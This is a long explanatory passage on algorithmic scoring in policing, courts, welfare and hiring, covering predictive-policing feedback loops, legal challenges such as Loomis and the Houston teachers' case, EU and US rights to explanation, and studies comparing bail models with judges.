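This is 52% when *x* is 50%, 72% when *x* is 70%, and 91% when *x* is 90%. It is always a little above the current share, so B eventually gets all the patrols, though its share of the crime would justify only 52%. With 100 balls of each color at the start, B's share would typically take about 1.6 million recorded crimes to reach 70%. Larger differences in crime speed this up, and so does giving less weight to old crimes, as PredPol does.

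Reports from the public weaken the feedback loop, because residents can call the police whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues compared the two Oakland areas with the most drug incidents, where estimated drug use would justify sending 56.7% of patrols to the busier one. The urn model sent 100% of patrols there when it used only crimes discovered by officers. If reported and discovered crimes are weighted equally, their formula gives about 60%, assuming that residents of both areas report crime at the true rate.

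They also proposed a fix that doesn't change the software. If officers spend 90% of their time in area A and 10% in area B, the department discards 90% of the crimes they discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. Two areas with equal crime then contribute equally to the data, since 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. In simulations with PredPol's algorithm, this brought the predictions close to the correct ratio, though they remained noisy. It would not correct the data if officers tended to overlook crime in one area.

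### Evidence from the field

The best field evidence against biased targeting comes from a randomized trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 small boxes to patrol. The map came from either PredPol's algorithm or a police analyst, chosen at random. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, found no significant difference in the racial mix of arrests between algorithm days and analyst days (*p* = 0.70). Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on algorithm days, but so did crime there, and arrests per crime were no higher. Brantingham and Mohler had co-founded PredPol.

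The algorithm in the trial predicted burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims usually report, so it had little of the data that drives the feedback loop in the urn model. Brantingham and colleagues warn that the result might not hold for arrests or for crimes that officers have discretion to pursue. They also had no data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest.

The trial could not have detected a slow feedback loop. The algorithm and the analysts took turns at random and presumably used the same crime records, so any distortion that built up would have affected both. The comparison also shows only that the algorithm was no worse than the analysts, whose own choices might have been biased.

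Nobody seems to have followed a full feedback loop in a working system over several years. The Markup (2021) explains that few independent studies exist because vendors have not released their raw data. The Oakland arrest records show that police data can be badly unrepresentative, and the doubling of arrests in Los Angeles shows that targeted places can generate many more police records. Whether those records distort later predictions depends on what the department feeds back into its model.

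Simulations can at least compare predictive policing with the methods it replaces. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) tested PredPol's method and simpler "hot spot" maps on Baltimore's crime records over 300 simulated days. One officer in a neighborhood had a 50% chance of detecting each crime, two had a 75% chance, and more officers raised the chance further. Both approaches developed feedback loops. PredPol's method detected the most crime in seven of eight scenarios and had the smallest average gap in police share between Black and White neighborhoods in five.

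Semsar and colleagues warn that PredPol might do worse over a longer period because its bias grew faster. Their results are mixed, since in most scenarios the gap in police share grew fastest under a hot spot map that used only the past month's crimes. In some scenarios the feedback loop sent more police to White neighborhoods. A feedback loop exaggerates the pattern it starts with, which can differ from city to city.

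### Predictive policing in 2026

Some departments rejected the technology early. According to Motherboard's *Minority Retort*, Oakland's police turned it down, and the nearby cities of Richmond and Milpitas dropped PredPol. Officials in the area doubted that predicting a crime would help prevent it.

Newer American systems also score individual drivers' movements. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes a US Border Patrol program that scans license plate records and flags vehicles with "suspicious" driving patterns for officers to stop. The Associated Press revealed the program in 2025. In September 2026, Techdirt's *predictive policing* page relayed a 404 Media report that Border Patrol units also analyze Americans' financial activity and pass the results to local police, who pull over people not suspected of any specific crime.

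If the Border Patrol judges such a system by what officers find in the cars they stop, its data will have selective labels. The agency can count the innocent drivers it stopped, but it cannot tell how many smugglers the system failed to flag, or whether random stops would have found just as much. It could find out by stopping a small random sample of cars, but that would mean stopping more people without any reason to suspect them.

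The civil liberties group Liberty says that police in Britain use algorithms to predict where crime will happen, who will commit it and who the victims will be. Its petition, *Demand Limits on Police AI*, asks for mandatory independent testing before deployment and continuous monitoring afterwards. Monitoring matters because a test before deployment cannot reveal a feedback loop that begins only when officers act on the predictions.

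## Why a score is hard to appeal

A lender never finds out which of the people it refused would have repaid. Letting them appeal might reveal some of the mistakes missing from its data. But O'Neil writes that thousands of teachers have heard "it's math, you wouldn't understand it" about their ratings. There are several obstacles to an appeal, and removing one usually leaves the others in place.

### Learning that there is a score

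People can't contest a score they don't know about, and employers' rejection emails rarely mention software. American government agencies must generally notify people before ending their benefits, but automation has weakened even that protection. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008), which set out the legal problem, reports that systems in California and Texas ended people's benefits without telling them first. A federal database for tracing parents matched the wrong man to a child-support debt of $206,000. He and his lawyer needed more than two months to convince the district attorney's office that it had the wrong person.

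A notice is of little use if it gives no reason. The benefits systems in Colorado and Texas kept no audit trail (a record of the facts and rules behind each decision), so officials could not work out why someone had been refused benefits.

Sometimes a score can be explained, but a company keeps the explanation secret. Northpointe treats the way COMPAS weighs its inputs as a trade secret. In Houston, the vendor that rated teachers kept its method from the school district as well as from the teachers.

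### Arguing with a probability

Even with full disclosure, a score would be hard to appeal because it is a probability. Suppose the lender in the loan example gives an applicant a score of 0.6 and refuses her. She says she would have repaid, and she may be right, since 60 of the 150 past borrowers with that score did. If another bank lends to her and she repays in full, that doesn't prove the score wrong, because a score of 0.6 means a 40% chance of repayment.

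Only the outcomes of a group of people can show that a score is wrong. Imagine that a lender gives loans to 100 people with a score of 0.3, meaning a 30% predicted chance of default, and 20 of them default. If the score were accurate, a result that far from 30 would occur by chance only about 3% of the time, so the score would look too high. The lender has the records for this test, but the applicant doesn't. A defendant in prison is in an even weaker position because he can't show what he would have done if he had been free.

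The applicant can argue instead that the model has put her in the wrong group. Among past borrowers with higher incomes and a missed bill, those with steady jobs defaulted far less often than the rest. An applicant from that group with a steady job has a good case, but only if the lender lets someone consider her job, which the model ignores.

### What an explanation leaves unexplained

Sonna and Grastien define an explanation as a set of facts that guarantees the decision and contains nothing unnecessary. Their method starts with everything recorded about a person and removes one fact at a time, putting a fact back if the decision could change without it. For the lender's applicant with a lower income and a missed bill, the explanation depends on the threshold. At 0.25, the missed bill is enough to guarantee refusal, so the method removes income. At 0.5, the explanation must include both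 facts.

In a model with more features, removing the facts in a different order can produce a different explanation of the same decision. Each would be correct, and an organization could choose the one least likely to provoke a complaint.

None of these explanations would justify the choice of target variable. Denise, the patient whose care cost less than Anna's although they were equally ill, might learn that the hospital turned her down because her past medical costs were low. That would be true, and she would find no mistake in her records. Her objection is that the hospital should have been predicting illness instead of cost. She couldn't raise that objection on a form for correcting personal data, and researchers needed the records of nearly 50,000 patients to prove it was right.

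### Nobody to answer for the mistake

Citron's main example is the Colorado Benefits Management System, which decided who qualified for food stamps and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into it. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on income limits that no law authorized. Newspapers reported that mistake, but the state took about two years to fix it. Meanwhile, caseworkers entered fictitious data to get around the system's errors.

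The programmers had in effect made policy without the authority to do so, and legislators had never seen the rules. An official who heard a cancer patient's appeal could restore her coverage, but the next patient would be refused under the same rule.

Officials may also trust the computer over the person in front of them. Citron draws on research into automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer instead of looking for evidence against it. People do this even when they suspect a malfunction. Caseworkers in Colorado, California and Texas reviewed and finalized computers' decisions but still let vast numbers of wrong ones through. American law disqualifies a hearing officer who has a financial stake in a case, but not one who thinks computers don't make mistakes.

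### One model, many refusals

A rejected applicant can normally try elsewhere, but this helps less if everybody uses the same model. Suppose that each of ten employers wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified person is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model with the same inputs and threshold, the chance is 20%. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, so an audit of any one of them would not reveal the difference.

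Julian Sanchez expects competition to correct most bad models, but he counts cases where many institutions repeat the same judgment among the hardest. He argues that the harm in these cases comes from how the institutions' processes interact, and that regulators are unlikely to spot it in advance.

### Who should pay to open the code

Citron's most original argument is about cost. US courts decide how much procedure an agency owes someone by applying a test from the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge*. They weigh the cost to the government of an extra safeguard against what the person stands to lose and how much the safeguard would reduce the risk of error. The safeguard is worthwhile when *Vd* > *C*, where *V* is the value of what is at stake, *d* is the reduction in the chance of a wrong decision and *C* is the cost. Courts don't actually calculate this, but the formula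 helps explain what goes wrong with software.

Suppose a woman loses benefits worth $3,000, and having an expert examine the code would reduce the chance of a wrongful refusal by 10 percentage points. The examination is worth $300 to her and costs $60,000, so a court that considered only her case would refuse it. But if the expert finds a bad rule and the programmers correct it, everyone assessed afterwards benefits at almost no extra cost. The examination is worth its cost when *NVd* > *C*, where *N* is the number of people affected, *V* is the value of each person's benefits, *d* is the reduction in the chance of a wrongful refusal, and *C* is the cost of the examination. In this example, it breaks even at 200 people. For comparison, Colorado's system made up to 11,000 errors a month.

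The test made more sense for the hearings that courts had in mind in the 1970s. When the Supreme Court refused full hearings to suspended schoolchildren, it was avoiding a cost that would have recurred with every suspension. An expert's report on software is mostly a one-time cost. But the first claimant cannot promise that the expert will find anything, so a court would have to accept that some expensive searches will turn up nothing.

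Citron also proposes cheaper measures. Agencies should build audit trails into their systems and test the software on difficult hypothetical cases before using it. Colorado had tried its system in a few counties for only twenty days. Hearing officers should explain in writing how far they relied on the computer, and they should learn about automation bias, since people trained to recognize it check a computer's suggestions more carefully.

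### Loomis and the secret weights

Eric Loomis faced several of these obstacles at his sentencing in Wisconsin. Prosecutors said that he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. In a plea agreement, he admitted trying to flee an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high on all three of its risk scales. The judge mentioned these ratings, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history on supervision when ruling out probation. The sentences totaled eleven years, six of them in prison.

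In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin unanimously rejected Loomis's appeal. Loomis had argued that he could not check his score's accuracy because Northpointe kept its method secret. The court answered that he could check the 21 questions and answers attached to his report, one of which recorded 12 arrests, and could argue that other facts made the score wrong. This helps a defendant whose record contains a mistake, but not one who accepts the record and thinks the formula gives old arrests too much weight.

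The secrecy also hampered the court. Loomis's lawyers said COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with other men. The court never found out which was true, but it upheld the use of sex because it believed this made the scores more accurate. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and received few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief, but the court had turned it down over her dissent.

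The court did set limits. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can safely stay in the community. Every report with a COMPAS score must also warn that:

- the method is secret
- the score describes groups and cannot identify a particular high-risk person
- some studies have found that such scores may rate minority defendants too high
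- nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population
- its makers designed it for prison and probation staff, not for sentencing.

A judge who reads these warnings learns that the score may be wrong, but not by how much or in which direction.

The limits are also hard to enforce. The trial judge said afterwards that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted this. Serious cases usually involve other reasons for a severe sentence, so a judge can nearly always say the same. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that courts may consider the score but not rely on it. A defendant would struggle to prove that a judge had ignored this distinction. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

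### The Houston teachers

From 2011–12 to 2015–16, value-added scores calculated by the SAS Institute, a software company, counted for a large part of Houston teachers' evaluations, and the district could dismiss teachers over the results. According to Courthouse News, the district announced a goal of firing 85% of the teachers it rated as ineffective. Education Week reports that the Houston Federation of Teachers sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers.

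In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were right. He rejected their other constitutional claims and found nothing wrong in principle with measuring teachers' performance. The problem was that the secrecy of the vendor, SAS, conflicted with the Constitution's guarantee of due process. He did not order SAS to reveal its method, reasoning that if a public employer cannot use a secret formula and still treat people fairly, it should stop using the formula and the company can keep its secret.

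The district settled in October 2017. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement ended the use of value-added scores to dismiss Houston's teachers, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. The case never reached trial, and the settlement doesn't bind other districts.

*The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) argues that the public accepts the great power of unelected agencies because it trusts their expertise. The Houston district's position was weak because it could not claim expertise in a rating that its own staff could not check.

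### Michigan and Arkansas

Michigan introduced MiDAS, a system to detect unemployment insurance fraud, in 2013. Gilman, writing in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, reports that over two years it accused more than 40,000 people without any human involvement and demanded repayment plus penalties of 400%. An audit later found that 93% of the accusations were wrong. By then, more than a thousand people had declared bankruptcy, and others had lost the chance of a job or a home because of damaged credit.

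Many claimants learned of the accusation too late to answer it. The agency sent questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped using once their benefits ended, then treated a failure to reply as a sign of fraud. Claimants also alleged that the system spread their earnings evenly over a period, as Robodebt did.

In 2019 a federal appeals court let a due process suit against agency officials continue. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that claimants could seek money from the state for violating their rights under the state constitution. *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion piece in The Contrarian, says the state paid $20 million.

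Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgment to set how many hours of home care disabled people received. The state then began entering each person's answers to a questionnaire into an algorithm that assigned a category with a fixed number of hours, and nurses could not change the result. Many people lost hours although their condition had not improved. Clients of Legal Aid of Arkansas sued, and in 2017 the state's Supreme Court upheld an order that temporarily stopped the cuts. In 2018 a judge struck down the new rule because the state had not properly notified the public before adopting it.

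The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020) treats adopting a formula without public comment as a ground for a lawsuit, separate from due process. An agency that replaces a nurse's judgment with a formula has made a new rule, and the public has a right to comment on new rules.

### Why some challenges succeeded

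The Houston teachers objected that they could not check their ratings, and the Arkansas claimants objected that the state had skipped a required step. Neither group had to prove that a particular score was wrong, so they avoided the problem of refuting a probability. Loomis also complained about procedure, but the judge in his case had other reasons for the sentence. In Michigan and Arkansas, the computer's output determined the outcome, so neither state could argue that the result would have been the same without it.

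The successful claimants also sued in groups, backed by a union or lawyers. A group can afford experts and can show a pattern that one person would never see. In Michigan, it helped that the fraud accusations were about past events, so an auditor could check them against the files, but an auditor can't look up whether a prisoner would have reoffended.

These victories have limits. A state that loses because it failed to consult the public can hold a consultation and adopt the algorithm again. Also, constitutional due process binds only governments, so a private employer could have used Houston's secret ratings without violating it.

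### What European law allows

The European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, covers companies as well as governments. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions to which the person explicitly consents. In those two cases, the organization must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

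Because of the word "solely", a credit agency could argue that it only calculated scores, while a bank could argue that its staff made the decisions. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The agency then has duties of its own, which makes it harder for each company to blame the other.

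In February 2025 the court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but Dun & Bradstreet did not necessarily have to disclose its algorithm. It might instead explain how different data would have changed the result. If a company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

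The EU's AI Act adds a right to explanation in Article 86. It applies to certain "high-risk" systems, including many used for hiring, credit and public benefits, even when the decision is not solely automated. People can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the rules for these high-risk systems to December 2, 2027. Article 86 depends on which systems count as high-risk, so people may find it hard to use before then.

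None of these provisions clearly lets an individual challenge the choice of target variable. Denise could learn that the hospital's model predicted cost, and perhaps how much higher her costs would have had to be for a different result. The hospital or its regulators would still decide whether the model should predict cost at all.

### What American law allows

Americans have the clearest right to reasons when they are refused credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the lender must give the specific principal reasons, usually no more than four, and may not simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The lender in the example would have to mention the missed bill. If that information came from a credit bureau and was wrong, the applicant could dispute it under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, and the bureau would generally have to investigate within 30 days. This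 procedure works well for correcting false inputs, but it doesn't give applicants a right to have a person reconsider the decision or a way to object to the weight the model gives a missed bill.

Colorado tried to go further with a 2024 AI law covering important decisions in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. People refused by an AI system would have received reasons, a chance to correct their data and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. The legislature postponed the law, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The new law still lets people correct wrong data and offers a qualified form of human review.

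The most important test for hiring is a lawsuit against Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability.

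Workday argued that it was not the employer and did not make hiring decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that it could still be liable as the employers' agent if, as Mobley alleged, employers had handed the job of screening out applicants to its software. In May 2025 the judge let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants over 40 across the country. Workday had told the court that employers using its tools rejected 1.1 billion applications during the period in question. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

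The case could make one company answerable for a model that many employers share, whereas a rejected applicant who sued a single employer would learn little about the others. But discrimination law helps only people who can connect their rejection to a protected characteristic. An applicant whom the software rejects everywhere because of an odd gap in their resume may have no claim.

### The case for some secrecy

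If a tax office published the exact pattern of deductions that triggers an audit, cheats would claim slightly less to avoid one. Caleb Watney cites this kind of gaming as a reason to keep some models' weights hidden. He adds that accuracy sometimes matters more than transparency, and that there may be a trade-off between them, though others dispute that trade-off. He makes an exception for criminal justice, where he wants any algorithm that takes away people's civil rights to be open source. He thinks this is worthwhile even though vendors might then have less reason to invent better tools.

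Gaming matters more for some features than for others. Loomis could not have reduced his 12 arrests by learning how much COMPAS counted them. A borrower who learns that missed bills matter and starts paying on time may become a better risk. Publishing a feature does damage when people can easily change it without changing the outcome, for example by adding a fashionable word to a resume. That is a reason to hide such a feature, but also to doubt that it belongs in the model.

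Someone can still scrutinize a scoring system that is kept secret from the public. The Austrian ruling lets a court examine a formula that the customer never sees, and the Houston ruling left the vendor's secret intact. Joe Collier exposed the St George's admissions program without reading its code.

Citron accepts that security may justify keeping the US government's "No Fly" algorithm from the public, but she warns that secrecy makes it harder for people to report that they were wrongly flagged. Those reports are needed because officials will study the algorithm if it misses a terrorist who gets on a plane, but probably not if it flags a four-year-old. An independent board with security clearance could count both kinds of error, though she expects courts to find such a review too expensive under the usual test.

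### Do people want appeals only to correct errors?

A company might reply that it would do more good by making its model more accurate than by hearing appeals. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested whether applicants agree. They recruited 1,919 American job seekers through an online panel, showed each of them eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems, and asked which system in each pair they would rather be judged by.

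The systems varied at random in six ways. They wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants, and the AI either decided alone or left the decision to a human. They might also offer an explanation, human review after a rejection, a human evaluation from the start, or an independent bias audit. The researchers varied each feature separately, so they could estimate how much each one changed the chance that people would choose a system.

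| Change to the system | Increase in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI makes suggestions and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI screens first and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Human review after a rejection (appeal) | 15.6 |
| Human evaluation available from the start | 12.9 |
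| Explanation of the decision | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

If people valued an appeal only for the mistakes it might correct, it should be worth about three times as much in a system that wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants as in one that rejects 10%. Given the average effect of 15.6 points, its value would rise from roughly 8 points to 23. Wang and colleagues found no significant change, and their test ruled out one larger than 3 points in either direction. Having a human make the initial decision also did not become more valuable as errors increased. It was worth 28.5 points at the lowest error rate and 23.9 at the highest.

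The result counts against the simplest version of the company's reply, but it doesn't show why people want an appeal. They may see it as a matter of respect. They may also suspect that a system with many errors would have a useless appeals process, which could offset the greater need for one. The participants did not know how often appeals succeeded, and an imaginary appeal takes no time or effort. Even the best system wrongly rejected one qualified applicant in ten, so participants were never asked whether they would want an appeal from a system that made no mistakes.

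New York City requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, the feature that job seekers in the experiment valued least. Employers there must also tell candidates how to request an alternative process, but they do not have to provide one.

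## Whether the models do worse than the people they replace

The job seekers in that experiment wanted a human to decide, but they couldn't know whether the human would decide better. Defenders of predictive models think that people often make worse decisions than models do, and that a model's faults are at least easier to find and correct.

### Which kind of bias is easier to find

In his reply to O'Neil, Caleb Watney argues that people are very bad at administering justice on their own, partly because they don't systematically revise their beliefs when they get new evidence. He thinks algorithms could offset some of these flaws, and his biggest fear is that O'Neil's readers will campaign against algorithms instead of for their responsible use.

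Julian Sanchez applies a similar argument to hiring. Prejudice in the labor market consists of millions of separate decisions at thousands of businesses. Each may look defensible, and the people making them are often unaware of their bias. If a company trains a model on those decisions, critics can challenge that one model. Sanchez therefore warns against rules that make it easier to fall back on human judgment, because the bias would remain but be harder to see.

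Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein developed this argument in a 2018 article, *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*. When a manager rejects a woman for a job, he can usually give a plausible reason, which he may sincerely believe. Nobody can rerun his decision with only her sex changed, the way Collier reran the program at St George's. The article also distinguishes the model that scores applicants from the process of building it, in which people choose the target variable, features and training data. Those choices can leave records. A court could read these records and retrain the model with another target to see who would have been hired. Obermeyer and colleagues, who included Mullainathan, did much the same with the health algorithm.

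The four authors want the law to make organizations keep these records and open them to investigators. They do not claim that algorithms are transparent by nature, and without such access the advantage over a human decision largely disappears. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin never established how COMPAS treated a defendant's sex, so the model was about as hard for that court to inspect as a judge's thinking.

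Laura Hudson, a journalist who also responded to O'Neil, was less willing to trust the models. She pointed out that even a biased person can decide to take a chance on somebody, which a model trained to repeat past decisions can't do. If algorithms really produce fairer outcomes, she wrote, "let them prove it first". Researchers have tried hardest to prove it for bail decisions.

### The New York bail study

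After an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Kleinberg, Ludwig and Mullainathan studied these decisions with the computer scientists Himabindu Lakkaraju and Jure Leskovec in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), which covers 758,027 decisions that followed arrests between 2008 and 2013. State law then required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would miss a court date. Judges released 73.6% of the defendants, and about 15% of those released missed court.

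The researchers trained a model to predict which defendants would miss court, using their age, current charges and criminal record, including earlier missed court dates. They left out race and sex, and set aside about 200,000 cases for a final test. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released missed court.

Comparing the model with the judges was difficult because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come to court, a problem called selective labels. The researchers got around this by using differences in leniency between judges, who see similar defendants because the shift schedule largely determines which judge hears a case.

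For example, suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 100 defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 15 miss court. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 12 miss court. Suppose the model then selects ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, and six of those ten had missed court. That leaves 80 released, as many as the strict judge released, but only nine of them miss court. The outcomes are known for everyone the model could select because the lenient judge released all 90.

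With the real cases, the model could match the stricter judges' reduction in missed court dates while jailing about half as many additional people. This method can only test a rule that is stricter than the most lenient judges, so it can't show what would happen if a court released people whom every judge jails.

To test a complete release rule, the researchers assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded features. On that assumption, using the model could have cut missed court dates by 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or jailed 41.9% fewer people with the same number of missed court dates. The second option would have meant jailing about 15% of defendants instead of 26%. Judges may have seen something in court that showed a defendant was a greater risk than the file suggested, so the researchers repeated the calculation with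 higher risks for the jailed defendants and still found gains, though smaller ones.

They also tested several rules that took account of race. Each rule in the table jails the same number of people. The second column gives missed court dates as a share of all defendants, including those in jail.

| Release rule | Missed court | Change from judges | Black share of those jailed | Hispanic share of those jailed |
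|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' decisions | 11.3% | | 57.3% | 31.6% |
| Model, no rule about race | 8.5% | −24.7% | 59.8% | 30.2% |
| Model, same racial shares as judges | 8.6% | −24.6% | 57.3% | 31.6% |
| Model, equal jailing rates for all races | 8.7% | −23.0% | 48.8% | 33.2% |

Without any rule about race, the model would have jailed slightly more Black defendants than the judges did. Making it jail every race at the same rate would have given up less than a tenth of the gain. This would require a court to use different thresholds for different races, which might be illegal in the United States.

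### What the judges may have been trying to do

The researchers warned that omitted payoff bias could make these gains misleading, because judges may have had aims that the model left out. If a judge knew the risk but released a parent anyway, and the parent then missed court, the study would count the release as a mistake.

The researchers could check some of these possible aims. A rule designed to reduce missed court dates also reduced re-arrests, including arrests for violent crimes, so the judges did not seem to be accepting more missed court dates in exchange for less crime. The gains also did not depend on jailing more Black or Hispanic defendants. But the researchers had no data on who depended on a defendant or whether the defendant would lose a job after a few nights in jail.

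In another test, the researchers trained a model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behavior. Releasing people according to these predictions also produced better results than the judges' real decisions. If judges departed from their usual practice because of useful things they noticed in court, the model should have done worse than the judges. The researchers concluded that many of these departures were noise. However, they again measured success by missed court dates, so a judge who occasionally showed mercy to a parent would look inconsistent too.

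The result also does not apply to every model that courts use. *Psychological AI* points out that COMPAS predicted no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. In the 2018 study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid that made this comparison, COMPAS was right about 65% of the time and the workers' pooled answers about 67%. The workers learned after each answer whether they had been right, which judges rarely do. When Zhiyuan Lin, Jongbin Jung, Sharad Goel and Jennifer Skeem removed this feedback in a 2020 study, people did worse than the algorithms.

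### What happened when judges received scores

No New York judge used the model in the study. Other courts have given judges simpler risk scores, and the results have been much less impressive than the simulation's.

Watney cites New Jersey, where the jail population fell by 20% in the first six months after a bail reform that introduced risk assessment software. But the state nearly eliminated cash bail at the same time, so the fall doesn't show what the software contributed. Watney claims that the reform would probably not have happened without the software, which is harder to test.

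In 2011, Kentucky made judges consider a risk score. Megan Stevenson studied more than a million criminal cases there and found that judges changed how they set bail, but releases rose only a little. Missed court dates and crime by released defendants also rose. Over time, the judges returned to their old habits.

Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac later studied Virginia, where judges received risk scores when sentencing people for nonviolent crimes. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but neither imprisonment nor reoffending fell detectably, partly because judges often ignored high scores for young defendants. Young people are more likely to reoffend, but many judges consider them less to blame. This is evidence that judges have aims besides predicting crime, as the New York researchers feared.

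The recommendation that comes with a score can affect judges separately from the information in the score. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 50%. Albright suggests that the recommendation protected judges from blame, because they could cite it if a released defendant committed a violent crime. A court that wanted fewer people in jail might welcome this effect, but it doesn't mean that judges are better at identifying dangerous defendants.

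Judges also differ in how well they use their discretion. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better. A rule against overrides would therefore improve most judges' decisions but make the best judges' decisions worse.

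The most direct evidence comes from a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In 1,891 cases, chance determined whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used score based on a defendant's age and record. Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and their coauthors reported in 2025 that seeing the score did not significantly improve the judge's decisions about when to require cash bail. The algorithm's recommendations would have been less accurate than the judge's decisions, mainly because they would have required cash bail from more people who would have caused no trouble. A large language model also did worse than the judge.

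Random assignment made the two sets of cases comparable, so the trial is strong evidence about the effect of showing judges the score in that county. It could still have missed a modest improvement. The comparison between the judge and the algorithm alone is less certain, because the algorithm never made any decisions and the researchers could only calculate a range for its errors. The score also came from a short list of weighted facts, while the New York model had learned from hundreds of thousands of cases. The trial therefore doesn't refute the New York estimates, but no court has yet demonstrated gains of that size.

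A randomized trial in child protection had a better result. Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills reported in 2025 that fewer children suffered injuries requiring hospital care when the workers screening calls could see a risk score. The workers did not simply follow the scores. Judging by their notes, they seem to have paid more attention to the details of the allegations, perhaps because the score had already summarized the family's history. Together, the workers and the model seem to have done better than either would have alone.

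### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing a model to screen welfare applications, and tried to avoid repeating the earlier Dutch scandals. Caseworkers were sending suspicious applications to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit applicants at home. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The new model, Smart Check, was supposed to take over the first screening, reduce the number of investigations and increase the proportion that found a problem. The city projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection.

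Smart Check was trained on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefit claims, and left out sex, nationality, age and postal code. The city chose a type of model whose workings people can follow, and flagged anyone with a score above 0.56. It consulted academics, the consulting firm Deloitte and a council of welfare recipients and advocates. The council persuaded the city to drop some variables, but in March 2022 it asked the city to stop the project. It wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using an algorithm on everyone was disproportionate.

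The city also gave its code and several versions of the model to Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that had investigated welfare algorithms in five European countries, so that it could check the city's work. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so city staff ran the newsroom's tests and sent back the totals. The totals for the original model show how much a judgment of its fairness depends on the measure used.

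| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest a bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests the opposite. Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly between groups.

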